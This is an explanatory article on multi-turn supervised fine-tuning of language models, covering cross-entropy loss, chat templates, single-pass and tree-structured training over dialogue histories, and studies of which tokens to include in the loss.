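# Multi-turn supervised fine-tuning: training language models on dialogue histories, and its limits for sequential decisions

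## Background: language models, fine-tuning and dialogue

Multi-turn supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on recorded conversations. The model receives a dialogue up to some point, and training raises the probability it gives to the reply that came next in the record. Developers use the method to turn a general text predictor into a chat assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and reads the results. The documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, an open-source training program, calls supervised fine-tuning the "simplest and most commonly used method" of adapting a language model to a dataset. It is simple because it treats a conversation as a list of separate prediction problems. Most of its known limits arise because a participant in a conversation makes a series of decisions, each of which affects what happens next.

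### Tokens and the cross-entropy loss

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Beam, an open-weight model developed by Reflection, has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities sum to one. To write, it draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats.

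Training runs the same calculation over existing text. The cross-entropy loss at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token in the text. A token predicted with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.61.

Suppose a doctor's note continues with the three tokens "order blood count", and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 in turn. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which add up to 2.30. The product of the three probabilities is 0.1, and the negative logarithm of 0.1 is also 2.30. The token losses always add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole passage, so lowering the loss makes the recorded text more probable. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that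 determine its output, to reduce the loss.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded token. If the note has "fever" and the model put most of its probability on "temperature", the loss is as high as if it had put that probability on "piano". The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the data, regardless of which continuation is best. Suppose doctors who face identical notes order a blood count 70% of the time and an X-ray 30% of the time. A model that gives the two orders probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, even if the blood count is the right choice every time.

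Developers first pretrain the model by applying this loss to a very large amount of general text (23.8 trillion tokens for Beam). The resulting model can plausibly continue almost any document, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions, since in ordinary documents a question is often followed by another question.

### Fine-tuning on one prompt and one response

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour that the developer wants. In the simplest case an example is a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The loss is

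$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),
$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position $t$. In practice the program joins prompt and response into one sequence, and a loss mask, a 0 or 1 for each token, keeps the prompt's tokens out of the sum.

The number of examples varies widely. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, used 1,000 hand-picked medical cases to prepare a model for a further stage of training. The mixture for the Arabic-centric models in *Jais 3* (2026) has 22.2 million examples.

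The term $y_{<t}$ in the formula refers to the recorded response, so the model's input during training never includes its own output. Suppose the record has "order a chest X-ray", and after "order a" the model gives "blood" a probability of 0.9. The loss at that position is large because the recorded word is "chest". But the input at the next position is still "order a chest", as in the record, so the model's prediction of "blood" has no effect on anything later in the example. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It is efficient because every input exists in advance, so the computer can process all positions of a long example at once.

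When the model is in use, no recorded text replaces the tokens it generates. If it samples "blood", that word becomes part of the input for every later token. The model may therefore have to continue from text unlike anything in its training examples, including its own mistakes.

### How a chat template turns roles into one sequence

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens and has no separate input identifying the speaker. Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages contain the developer's instructions, user messages contain what the person writes, assistant messages contain the model's responses, and tool messages contain the output of programs the model calls. A chat template is the rule that converts this list into one sequence.

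In the usual scheme, each turn consists of a special opening token, the name of the role, the text and a special closing token. Suppose a patient reports three days of fever, the model orders a blood count, and the laboratory's system returns a figure. The flattened sequence has the complaint in a turn labelled "user", the order in one labelled "assistant" and the result in one labelled "tool". To get the next response, the software adds an opening token and the word "assistant", and lets the model continue.

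The model stops when it produces the closing marker, which it has to learn from examples like any other token. Hugging Face warns users to match the end-of-sequence token to the template, or responses may not terminate correctly. A model that does not produce the marker could go on to write the user's next message, since the roles are also text to predict.

Templates also determine how tool use is represented. *Jais 3* lists the available tools in the system turn and treats a tool call as part of the assistant's turn, so that the model learns to produce the call. A template may also remove text. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the template keeps this reasoning during a series of tool calls, then drops it once the user sends a new message. The model therefore may not see everything it wrote earlier.

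### A conversation as a series of decisions

In an experiment similar to the doctor example, Qiu and colleagues trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to diagnose patients. The model starts with the patient's complaint and medical history. It then orders medical tests one at a time, reading each result before it chooses another test or gives a final diagnosis.

Reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn from the consequences of actions, supplies a vocabulary for this. Everything in the dialogue before a given response is the history: the complaint, the earlier orders and their results. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible response, given the history. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn interaction, write it as $\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t)$, for response $r_t$ after history $h_t$ (they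 also allow for extra inputs such as a memory store). The policy is no new component. A response is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the next-token probabilities that the model already computes:

$$
\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t) = \prod_{k} p_\theta(r_{t,k} \mid h_t, r_{t,<k}).
$$

The environment is whatever responds to the model, which in a clinic means the patient and the laboratory. Because they could not experiment on patients, Qiu and colleagues built a simulator, a second language model trained on hospital records to predict the result of any test the diagnosing model might order. The simulator's input includes the patient's true diagnosis, which it needs to produce fitting results. The diagnosing model does not see this diagnosis.

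A trajectory is one interaction, from the first message to the last. Its horizon is the number of successive decisions in it, which depends on what counts as a decision. Qiu and colleagues capped a consultation at 12 rounds and the model's output at 8,192 tokens, so the same case could involve about a dozen decisions if each round counts as one, or several thousand if each token does.

The doctor's task is sequential because the choice of test determines what information the doctor receives. A doctor who never orders the chest X-ray has to diagnose without knowing what it would have shown. Li and colleagues call a task "interactive" only when the model's response affects what it sees later, and they contrast such tasks with fixed collections of histories and targets. A model can do well on a fixed collection and still be untested on the histories that its own choices produce.

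Qiu and colleagues evaluated their simulator under both conditions. In the first, it predicted each test result from the patient's true earlier results, and a judge model scored how close the prediction came to the real one. In the second, which resembles actual use, it used the results it had generated earlier in the same case, and the judge checked the whole chain for contradictions. The judge found 96.9% of its chains consistent, against 88.8% for a simulator built on the general-purpose model DeepSeek-v3. Because the two conditions were scored differently, the experiment does not measure how much accuracy the simulator loses when it reads its own output.

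### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the recorded actions of a demonstrator, who may be a person or a stronger model. When the actions are written responses, behaviour cloning is the same procedure as supervised fine-tuning on dialogues, with the same loss.

Qiu and colleagues took their recorded actions from hospital records, which they had DeepSeek-v3 rewrite as 15,324 dialogues. Each assistant message gives a provisional diagnosis and the next test, with a reason for ordering it, and the following user message contains the result. The tests and results come from the records, but DeepSeek-v3 wrote the reasoning. The "user" is in effect the laboratory, so the role names only loosely describe the parties behind them. The researchers fine-tuned their models on 1,000 of the dialogues to predict the assistant's messages, mainly so that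 the models would produce well-formed, sensible responses before the next stage.

That next stage was reinforcement learning, which lets the model act in the environment, scores the results, and makes the responses in higher-scoring trajectories more probable. It requires a way to score results instead of the recorded responses that behaviour cloning copies.

### Where the conversations come from

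Early open datasets for fine-tuning contained little conversation. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) compared twelve of them in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, and in nine, every example was a single prompt with a single response. One of the exceptions was ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to post online, which averaged 3.2 exchanges (a user message and the reply) each. In March 2023, LMSYS created *Vicuna* by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on about 70,000 such conversations. The team adapted the training code of Alpaca, a Stanford project that used single-prompt data, so that the loss covered the chatbot's side of a multi-turn dialogue. They also raised the maximum length of an example from 512 to 2,048 tokens and split longer conversations into pieces.

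Logged conversations with real users are still short on average. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 1.61 exchanges in WildChat, a collection of 3.2 million conversations, and 2.02 in another collection of a million. ShareChat's own collection averages 4.62, but it consists of conversations that people thought worth sharing, which are probably longer than most. The shortness of real conversations may be one reason developers now use a simulated user to extend real opening prompts. For Beam, Reflection took prompts from WildChat and generated conversations of 1 to 32 turns. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the simulated user follows hand-written strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption.

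How common multi-turn data is in current training depends heavily on the developer's aims. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) examined two large open mixtures. In Tulu 3, which leans towards mathematics and code, 95% of the examples were single-turn, while in SmolTalk, which is meant for small conversational models, 70% were multi-turn. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) still describes open recipes as mostly single-turn. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 10,000 additional synthetic conversations, and a judge compared its answers late in a conversation with its own answers to the same questions asked alone. The judge preferred the late answers 43% of the time, up from 30% before the additional training. The model's scores on single-turn tests of knowledge and instruction-following fell by about five points each, which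 Graf and colleagues tentatively attribute to the quality of the models that wrote the new data. For one of the two specialised models that Reflection combined into Beam, multi-turn conversations with a user made up 15% of the fine-tuning examples and 25% of the tokens.

These shares understate how much training involves long histories, because developers usually count only the user's messages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* separates "multi-turn" tasks, with several user messages, from "multi-step" tasks, with several tool calls. Coding agents mostly do multi-step work, in which one request is followed by a long alternation of commands and results. Agentic coding accounts for about 75% of the fine-tuning tokens in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which labels much of that data "single-turn". If every message counts as a turn, including those from tools, such a trajectory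 may have dozens of turns. As in a long conversation, the model must choose its next response given a history that its earlier responses helped to produce.

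## The training example: a dialogue history and the next response

Multi-turn fine-tuning cuts each recorded dialogue into pairs. A pair consists of a history and the response that came next in the record. In the notation of Qiu and colleagues, the history before response $t$ is

$$
h_t = (u_1, r_1, \dots, u_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, u_t),
$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_t$ are the user's messages and $r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}$ are the earlier responses. The target $y_t$ is the recorded response to $h_t$. Over a dataset of $M$ pairs, numbered by $j$, the loss is

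$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} \log P_\theta\big(y_t^{(j)} \mid h_t^{(j)}\big).
$$

Each term is itself a sum over the tokens of the response:

$$
-\log P_\theta(y_t \mid h_t) = -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta(y_{t,k} \mid h_t, y_{t,<k}).
$$

This is the ordinary loss for one prompt and one response, with the whole history as the prompt.

In the diagnosis data, $u_1$ contains the patient's complaint and medical history, $y_1$ orders the first test, $u_2$ gives the result, and $y_2$ orders the next test. The text of the first order is the target in the first pair and part of the input in every later pair, where it is called $r_1$. During training, the $r$ terms come from the record, although Qiu and colleagues describe them as the model's responses.

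A dialogue with $T$ responses yields $T$ pairs, and its loss is the sum of their losses. A consultation with twelve responses therefore gives twelve training examples, with histories that grow from the patient's complaint alone to a record that includes every test result.

### One pass over the whole dialogue

Processing each pair separately repeats a lot of work, because each history includes all the earlier turns. For example, a dialogue of three exchanges might have user messages of 20, 15 and 5 tokens and responses of 10, 40 and 150. Ignoring the few tokens that the chat template adds, the three pairs have 30, 85 and 240 tokens, so processing them separately means processing 355 tokens, when the whole dialogue has only 240.

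| Pair | Tokens in the history | Tokens in the response | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| 3 | 90 | 150 | 240 |
| Total | 155 | 200 | 355 |

The third pair contains the entire dialogue, because its history includes both earlier exchanges. A single pass of the model over its 240 tokens is enough to compute all three losses.

This works because of how attention is masked in a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Attention is the operation through which each position gets information from other positions. An attention mask specifies which positions each one can read, and in a language model it normally blocks all later ones. (The loss mask is separate and does not affect what the model can read.) The second response in the example starts at position 46. When the model predicts the token there, it can read positions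 1 to 45, which contain exactly the second pair's history. The 150 tokens of the third response are in the same sequence but do not affect that prediction, so the model gives the token the same probability as it would if the second pair were processed alone.

The same holds for each of the 200 response tokens. With a loss mask of 1 on those tokens and 0 on the 40 user tokens, the single pass gives the same summed loss as the three separate pairs. The sums are equal for any parameter values, so their gradients, which the training program uses to adjust the parameters, are equal too. Training can still differ in practice. A program that shuffles separate pairs may put them in different batches, so that the parameters change between one pair and the next. A program that averages losses instead of adding them may also give a token a different weight in the two arrangements.

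In this example the single pass saves 115 of 355 tokens, about a third. The saving is modest because most of the text is in the last response, which training on separate pairs also processes only once. With $T$ exchanges of equal length, training on separate pairs processes $(T+1)/2$ times as many tokens as a single pass, or 5.5 times as many for ten exchanges and 25.5 for fifty. *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Goru, Mehta and Jain, 2025) points out that open-source training programs such as LLaMA Factory have the single pass built in for ordinary dialogues.

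### When the history changes from turn to turn

The equivalence holds only if the tokens of each history are exactly the tokens that begin the complete dialogue. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* calls a chat template "prefix-preserving" if it renders earlier messages identically whatever follows them. Some widely used templates don't do this. In Hugging Face's example, a user asks for 2 times 3 and a Qwen3 model calls a multiplication tool. The template puts an empty pair of reasoning markers before the call when the call is the last message, but omits them once the tool's result follows. Hugging Face's training library can substitute a patched template that always keeps the markers.

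The same templates also delete real reasoning, which is a larger discrepancy than an empty pair of markers. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* explains that the Qwen3 template strips the reasoning from every response before the user's latest message. The Nemotron 3 Nano template does the same.

Suppose the three responses in the example begin with 6, 30 and 100 tokens of reasoning, which leaves answers of 4, 10 and 50 tokens. By the time the third response is due, the template has deleted the 36 tokens of reasoning in the first two, so the history has 54 tokens instead of 90. A program that joins the full dialogue would train the third response on a history that never occurs in use. In a medical dialogue, the first response's reasoning might include a plan to order an X-ray if the blood count came back high. The model could learn to follow such plans, but the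 template would delete them when the model is used with a real patient. The token positions would also be wrong, since the third response would start at position 91 instead of 55.

Deleted reasoning is one of several causes. *Tree Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists others that arise in agents: tool calls that run in parallel, sub-agents with their own contexts, and programs that shorten the history when it gets long. Storing a response as text and later converting it back to tokens is another cause the paper mentions, because the new tokens may differ from those the model originally produced.

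Summaries change the history more drastically. *QwenGyre* (2026), which describes a system for reinforcement learning on very long tasks, gives the example of an agent that periodically replaces its old context with a summary. This splits the dialogue into two branches. The first continues the original conversation up to the request for a summary, and the second restarts from the system prompt, with the summary in a new user message. If the model wrote the summary, its tokens can be a target in the first branch, but they are only input in the second.

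How often the problem arises depends on the model. Fireworks, a company that trains and serves open models, documents "interleaved" templates, which delete old reasoning when the user sends a new message, and "preserved" templates, which keep it. Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5 support only the interleaved form, while their successors Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.6 support both. Qwen 3.8 and GLM 5.3 keep reasoning by default, and Kimi K2.7 Code always keeps it. DeepSeek V4 keeps it only in dialogues that declare tools. So for several recent model families, a long dialogue can again be one training example.

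For GLM 5.1, however, keeping the reasoning does not restore the equivalence. A new message can change the markers around the reasoning in an earlier response, so the shorter dialogue is not always an exact prefix of the longer one. Fireworks therefore splits GLM 5.1 dialogues even in preserved mode.

### Splitting the dialogue into separate examples

The simplest remedy is to go back to separate pairs and render each history as the model will see it in use. Fireworks does this with one example per user message, so an example can include several target responses, but each response is a target exactly once. Suppose the model answers a first question, then handles a second by calling a tool, reading the result and giving an answer. The first example trains the model on the first answer. The second example removes that answer's reasoning from the history and trains the model on both the tool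 call and the final answer. These two responses can share an example because the template keeps all the reasoning that follows the latest user message.

The choice of which responses count towards the loss can affect how much training a model gets from each conversation. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a 12-billion-parameter coding model that JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, built from the same source data. The Instruct version answers directly, so JetBrains removed all reasoning from its data and computed the loss on every response in a conversation. The Thinking version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its loss covers only the final response and the reasoning for that response, with earlier turns used as input. To get more training from each conversation, JetBrains created up to five examples from it, each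 with a later response as the target.

The Instruct run used about 47 billion tokens over three passes through the data, and the Thinking run used about 167 billion. Only part of the difference comes from repeated histories. The Thinking examples also contain reasoning, which is often longer than the answer, and JetBrains excluded conversations without it. With the cap of five, at least seven responses in a twelve-response conversation never serve as a target.

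Some training setups keep the dialogue whole and train on fewer responses. XTuner, another open-source training program, does this by default for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. According to *Chat Template Description*, a page in its documentation, XTuner removes the reasoning from every response except the last and computes the loss only on that last response. In a dialogue of ten responses, the model therefore gets no training signal from the first nine. A user can turn this restriction off, but training on the earlier responses without their reasoning would teach the model to answer without reasoning.

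Agents that operate a computer through screenshots need separate examples because they usually keep only a few screenshots, each of which takes up many tokens. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, had a vision-language model carry out tasks on simulated desktops. At each step, the model received the goal, the three most recent screenshots and a text summary of older steps. The researchers then turned each trajectory of $T$ steps into $T$ examples, each with the same layout the model had seen at that step. This produced 3.1 million examples from 93,000 trajectories, about 33 per trajectory.

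Jung and colleagues justify the expansion partly by saying that one example per trajectory would waste most of the supervision, which is true if only the last step counts towards the loss. If the loss included every response, one sequence could in principle train every step, as in an ordinary dialogue. Their stronger reason is that training should match use, and a joined trajectory would show the model old screenshots that it will not have when it acts.

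Fine-tuning on this data for one epoch raised the success rate of UI-TARS, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 26.3% to 45.0% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. Fine-tuning the same model on AgentNet, a collection of human demonstrations, lowered the rate to between 8% and 10%. The datasets differ in their tasks and in who performed them, so the comparison is weak evidence of the value of the expansion itself.

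### A single pass with duplicated answers

Separate examples are correct but slow, so researchers have looked for ways to get the same loss from one sequence. When the only change to the history is deleted reasoning, it is not enough to join the dialogue into one sequence and mask attention from later turns to earlier reasoning. An answer's tokens attend to the reasoning that came before them, so the model's internal representation of the answer depends on that reasoning. A later turn that attends to the answer would still receive some of the deleted information indirectly.

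*One-Pass to Reason* (Goru, Mehta and Jain, 2025) solves this by including each answer twice, as a target copy that can attend to the reasoning and a history copy that cannot. For exchange $i$, let $h_i$ now stand for the user's message alone, $t_i$ for the reasoning, and $r_i^{\text{out}}$ and $r_i^{\text{in}}$ for the target and history copies of the answer. In the rules below, "earlier history" means the user messages and history copies from previous exchanges.

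| Segment | What it can read, besides its own earlier tokens | Where its positions start | Counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message $h_i$ | Earlier history | After $r_{i-1}^{\text{in}}$ | No |
| Reasoning $t_i$ | Earlier history, $h_i$ | After $h_i$ | Yes |
| Target copy $r_i^{\text{out}}$ | Earlier history, $h_i$, $t_i$ | After $t_i$ | Yes |
| History copy $r_i^{\text{in}}$ | Earlier history, $h_i$ | After $h_i$ | No |

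The attention mask is "block-sparse" because it allows or blocks whole segments at a time, and it blocks many of them. Position numbers must also be assigned carefully, since a transformer uses them to represent how far apart two tokens are. In the example with reasoning, the second user message ends at position 39. The 30 tokens of reasoning take positions 40 to 69, and the target copy of the answer takes 70 to 79. The history copy also starts at 40 and ends at 49, so the third user message begins at position 50, as it would without the reasoning. Two segments can share position numbers because the mask prevents attention between them.

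With these rules, the model predicts each target token from the same tokens, at the same relative positions, as it would in a separate example. It therefore gives the target token the same probability, and the total loss is the same. Goru and colleagues prove this for any model whose output depends only on its input tokens, their positions and the attention pattern.

On Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, the method was 1.05, 1.21 and 1.22 times as fast, respectively, as the best version of separate training, and used about a third more memory. The tests used 8,797 mathematics tutoring conversations to which another model had added reasoning. The gains were small partly because the custom mask required slower attention software. Compared with separate training on that same software, the method was 1.44 to 1.54 times as fast. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the method was 0.93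 times as fast as separate training on conversations of one to five exchanges, and 1.23 times as fast on those of eight to sixteen.

The three-exchange example shows why short conversations gain so little. The separate examples now contain 30, 79 and 204 tokens, or 313 in total. Goru and colleagues' formula counts each user message and each piece of reasoning once and each answer twice, which gives 304. Fifty of those tokens are the history copy of the final answer, which no later turn uses.

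### Shared histories as a tree

A more general approach treats the examples as branches of a tree. Their shared history is the trunk, and each target branches off where its own history ends. The program processes the trunk only once. Each token can attend only to earlier tokens on the path from the start of the trunk to its own position. Wang and colleagues take this approach in *Tree Training* and describe Goru and colleagues' method as a special case.

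Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoT-Factory*, give formulas for the saving. They use the method to train a model that reconstructs the missing reasoning behind an agent's recorded actions. If the history before target $t$ has $p_t$ tokens and the branch for that target has $\ell_t$, the two arrangements process

$$
L_{\text{separate}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t + \ell_t), \qquad L_{\text{tree}} = p_T + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t
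$$

tokens. In the example with reasoning, the trunk has 54 tokens and the three branches have 10, 40 and 150, which makes 254 in all. That is 59 fewer than with separate examples. The branches are long compared with the trunk, so the saving is small here too.

Agents with long histories and short actions benefit far more. *Robostral Navigate* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that steers a robot using an instruction and a stream of camera images. In use, the model sees past images but not the correct past actions, so its developers put the images in the trunk and each recorded action in its own branch. Otherwise, the model would learn to rely heavily on earlier recorded actions when predicting later ones, because one correct action is often a strong clue to the next. The tree reduced the number of training tokens by a factor of 22 and the training time from months to days. *The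 MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports speed-ups of up to 40 times from the same idea in training agents.

Some recent models need a further adjustment because they combine attention with recurrent layers, which pass a running state from each token to the next regardless of the attention mask. For these models, both *Tree Training* and *CoT-Factory* start each branch with the state from the point where it attaches to the trunk, so that nothing leaks in from the previously processed branch.

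A tree still needs histories with a common beginning. In the layout of Jung and colleagues, histories have little of their beginning in common, because the summary of old steps sits at the front of the system message and grows as the task goes on. After the first few steps, the text before each screenshot differs from one example to the next, so the model has to process the screenshot again for each example.

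### The case for keeping trajectories whole

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowCoder-A1*, argue against splitting trajectories into separate examples. Their model answers questions by querying a large database of facts over several rounds of reasoning, queries and results. They fine-tuned it on complete trajectories and masked the loss on the database's results. With splitting, they argue, keeping the full history in every example means processing the same text many times, while keeping only a recent window takes less computation but may cut off something the model needs, such as an early query result that matters for the final answer.

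The first half of the argument is about extra computation, most of which shared-prefix training removes when the histories overlap. The second half depends on what information the model has during use. The KnowCoder-A1 agent reads its entire past, including its earlier reasoning, before each step. Training on whole trajectories therefore matches its real histories, while a shorter training window would hide information it will have during use. The desktop agents of Jung and colleagues lose old screenshots during use as well as in training. Training them on full trajectories would create a mismatch, and no training format can undo the loss of distant information, because it results from the agents' design.

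A whole trajectory must fit within the model's maximum sequence length. Cutting off the start of an overlong trajectory would remove evidence that the recorded responses relied on. *Seer* (2026), which trains a model to score the partial trajectories of research agents, excludes trajectories that exceed the limit. This keeps the remaining histories intact but leaves the longest interactions out of training.

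## Which tokens count towards the loss

A single pass over a dialogue produces a prediction at every position, including those inside the user's messages, and the loss mask determines which of them count. For a dialogue flattened into tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, with a mask value $m_k$ of 0 or 1 for each token, the loss is

$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} m_k \log p_\theta(x_k \mid x_{<k}).
$$

Even when a token's mask value is 0, training still adjusts how the model uses that token to predict later ones.

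The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) derives the usual mask by splitting the log-probability of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ in two:

$$
\log p_\theta(x, y) = \log p_\theta(x) + \log p_\theta(y \mid x).
$$

Fine-tuning on a prompt and response normally leaves the prompt tokens out of the loss and trains only on the response. The loss for a dialogue can likewise be split into one term per turn. If every token counts, the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole conversation, and the model learns to write both the user's turns and the assistant's. If only the responses count, the model learns to write only the assistant's turns.

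### Four masks on one dialogue

The dialogue from the previous section has user messages of 20, 15 and 5 tokens and responses of 10, 40 and 150. Suppose the second response is a mistake.

| Mask | Tokens that count | What the model learns to write | What training loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 240 | Both parties' turns | Focus: 40 tokens train it to imitate the user |
| All responses | 200 | Every response, including the mistake | Practice at predicting the user |
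| Final response only | 150 | The last response | Two of the three decisions |
| Responses without the bad one | 160 | The first and third responses | Anything useful in the second response |

Here the user's messages are a sixth of the text, but in an agent's trajectory, tool results can easily be longer than the agent's own writing, so a loss on all tokens would mostly train the model to predict its environment. In Qiu and colleagues' diagnosis dialogues, the "user" messages contain laboratory results, so a model trained on all tokens would learn to predict the results of the tests it orders. That might teach it some medicine, but it would also make the model better at inventing a plausible result if it failed to stop at the end of its turn.

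The standard choice is to compute the loss on all responses, which gives the same total loss as training on each response separately with its history. Computing the loss on only the final response suits templates that delete earlier reasoning, which is why XTuner does this for GPT-OSS. It also suits data in which someone has checked only the last response. But on a diagnosis dialogue, the model would be trained only to give the diagnosis and not to order tests, unless other examples ended at the earlier turns.

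Removing a bad turn from the loss is different from deleting it from the dialogue. Suppose the doctor orders an irrelevant test, notices the error and orders the right one. If the first order disappears from the text, the correction refers to something that never happened. If it stays in the history with a mask of 0, the model can learn to recover from the error without learning to make it. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on a family of models that operate desktop software and websites, describes a training set that keeps trajectories in which the agent makes an error, corrects it and completes the task. With a loss on every response, such trajectories teach the error along with the correction. The difficulty with masking the error is that someone, or some program, has to find it first. (The same device can exclude the learner's own turns when a learner and a demonstrator wrote a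 trajectory together.)

### An ablation in persona dialogue

Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) directly compared masked and unmasked loss in *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, where they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to play film characters. Each training example had the character's short biography, the other speaker's biography, the dialogue so far and the character's next turn. They computed the loss on every token in the sequence for one version of the model, and only on that final turn for the other.

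Two copies of each model then talked to each other for eight turns. A separate judge model read the dialogue and tried to pick the character's biography from three candidates. The researchers also measured copying as the percentage of dialogues in which a speaker's turns shared at least one rare word with a biography.

| Measure (%) | No fine-tuning | Loss on all tokens | Loss on final turn |
|---|---|---|---|
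| Judge correct, seeing the partner's biography and turns | 95.3 | 84.0 | 83.1 |
| Judge correct, seeing the partner's biography only | 95.7 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| Judge correct, seeing the partner's turns only | 94.7 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Judge correct, seeing neither | 96.2 | 71.2 | 67.2 |
| Character copies own biography | 42.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Character copies partner's biography | 31.7 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Partner copies character's biography | 29.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

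Occhipinti and colleagues chose the masked loss because it reduces copying while keeping the characters recognisable. The table supports that choice only weakly. Fine-tuning with or without masking removed nearly all the copying. Compared with the unmasked loss, masking lowered two of the three copying rates and raised the third. The drop in characters copying their own biographies, from 2.95% to 2.65%, amounts to about 13 of 4,375 dialogues. Masking also lowered accuracy by up to four points. The unmasked model could plausibly copy more because its targets include the biographies, so it practises writing biographical text.

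The experiment also changes two things at once. The masked version excludes the biographies and the other speaker's lines from the loss, but it also excludes the character's own earlier turns. The experiment therefore compares the first and third masks in the earlier table, and doesn't test the standard mask, which includes all responses in the loss.

### Should the instructions count at all?

One reason to mask everything except the responses is that a chat assistant never has to write the user's messages, so learning to do so is at best a side task. It can also do harm. For example, customer-service logs contain insults, and a model trained on every token learns to produce them along with the polite replies. System prompts are often long and identical across thousands of examples, so without masking, much of the training may go towards memorising one text. This matters most for developers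 who train a small adapter, a set of added parameters, instead of the whole model, because the adapter has less capacity. Training on every token also makes it harder to study how a model generalises from its training, because an odd behaviour may come from the user's messages.

However, training a model to predict text that the finished assistant will never need to write often helps, and pretraining consists almost entirely of this. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied the loss to the instruction as well as the output. In the most favourable case, this more than doubled the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares answers. The gains were largest when long instructions came with brief outputs, or when there were few training examples. They attribute the gains to reduced overfitting, because a model with little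 response text to learn from soon starts to memorise it, and the instructions provide more text. They suggest the method for such cases, not as a general replacement for training on outputs alone.

*Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) reaches a compatible result using a "prompt loss weight", a number that multiplies the loss on prompt tokens. The weight had a statistically significant effect when the training data had short completions. With a well-chosen weight, models trained on short completions did better on tests that call for short answers than models trained on long completions. The paper attributes the effect to two competing forms of regularisation (pressure against overfitting) and rejects the common explanation that prompt loss makes training more stable.

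The broadest claim comes from Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, who gave prompts and responses separate weights:

$$
L = -\frac{1}{n}\Big[\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \log p_\theta + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{response}} \log p_\theta\Big],
$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The usual mask is $\lambda_p = 0$ and $\lambda_r = 1$. They tried 35 combinations of weights on five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, which made 525 training runs, and averaged the results of each run over five benchmarks. The usual mask was never the best of the 35 in any of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best combination beat it by 6.55% on average.

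These numbers are weaker evidence against the usual mask than they seem. If the 35 combinations differed only by chance, any particular one would have a 65% chance of never coming first in 15 pairings. The 6.55% figure compares the highest of 35 scores with the score of a single fixed choice, on the same benchmarks used to pick the winner. The gain was below 5% in nine of the 15 pairings and above 10% in the other six. For Mistral-7B on Tülu-v2, the largest dataset, the winning combination gave the prompt no weight. Its 1.6% gain therefore came from multiplying the usual masked loss by a constant, which at most changes the learning rate.

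Chatterjee and colleagues also trained every model further on pairs of better and worse responses, which gives a somewhat fairer estimate. Afterwards, the models whose loss weights had scored best before this stage were 2.44% ahead of those that had started from the usual mask.

They also looked for the best weights on each benchmark separately. The best prompt weight was above zero in 43 of 75 cases, which they take as strong evidence against ignoring prompts. But it was zero in the other 32, or 43%, while a random pick from their grid would give zero 14% of the time. Their results are therefore compatible with the usual mask being a good default, even though other weights do better on some datasets and tests.

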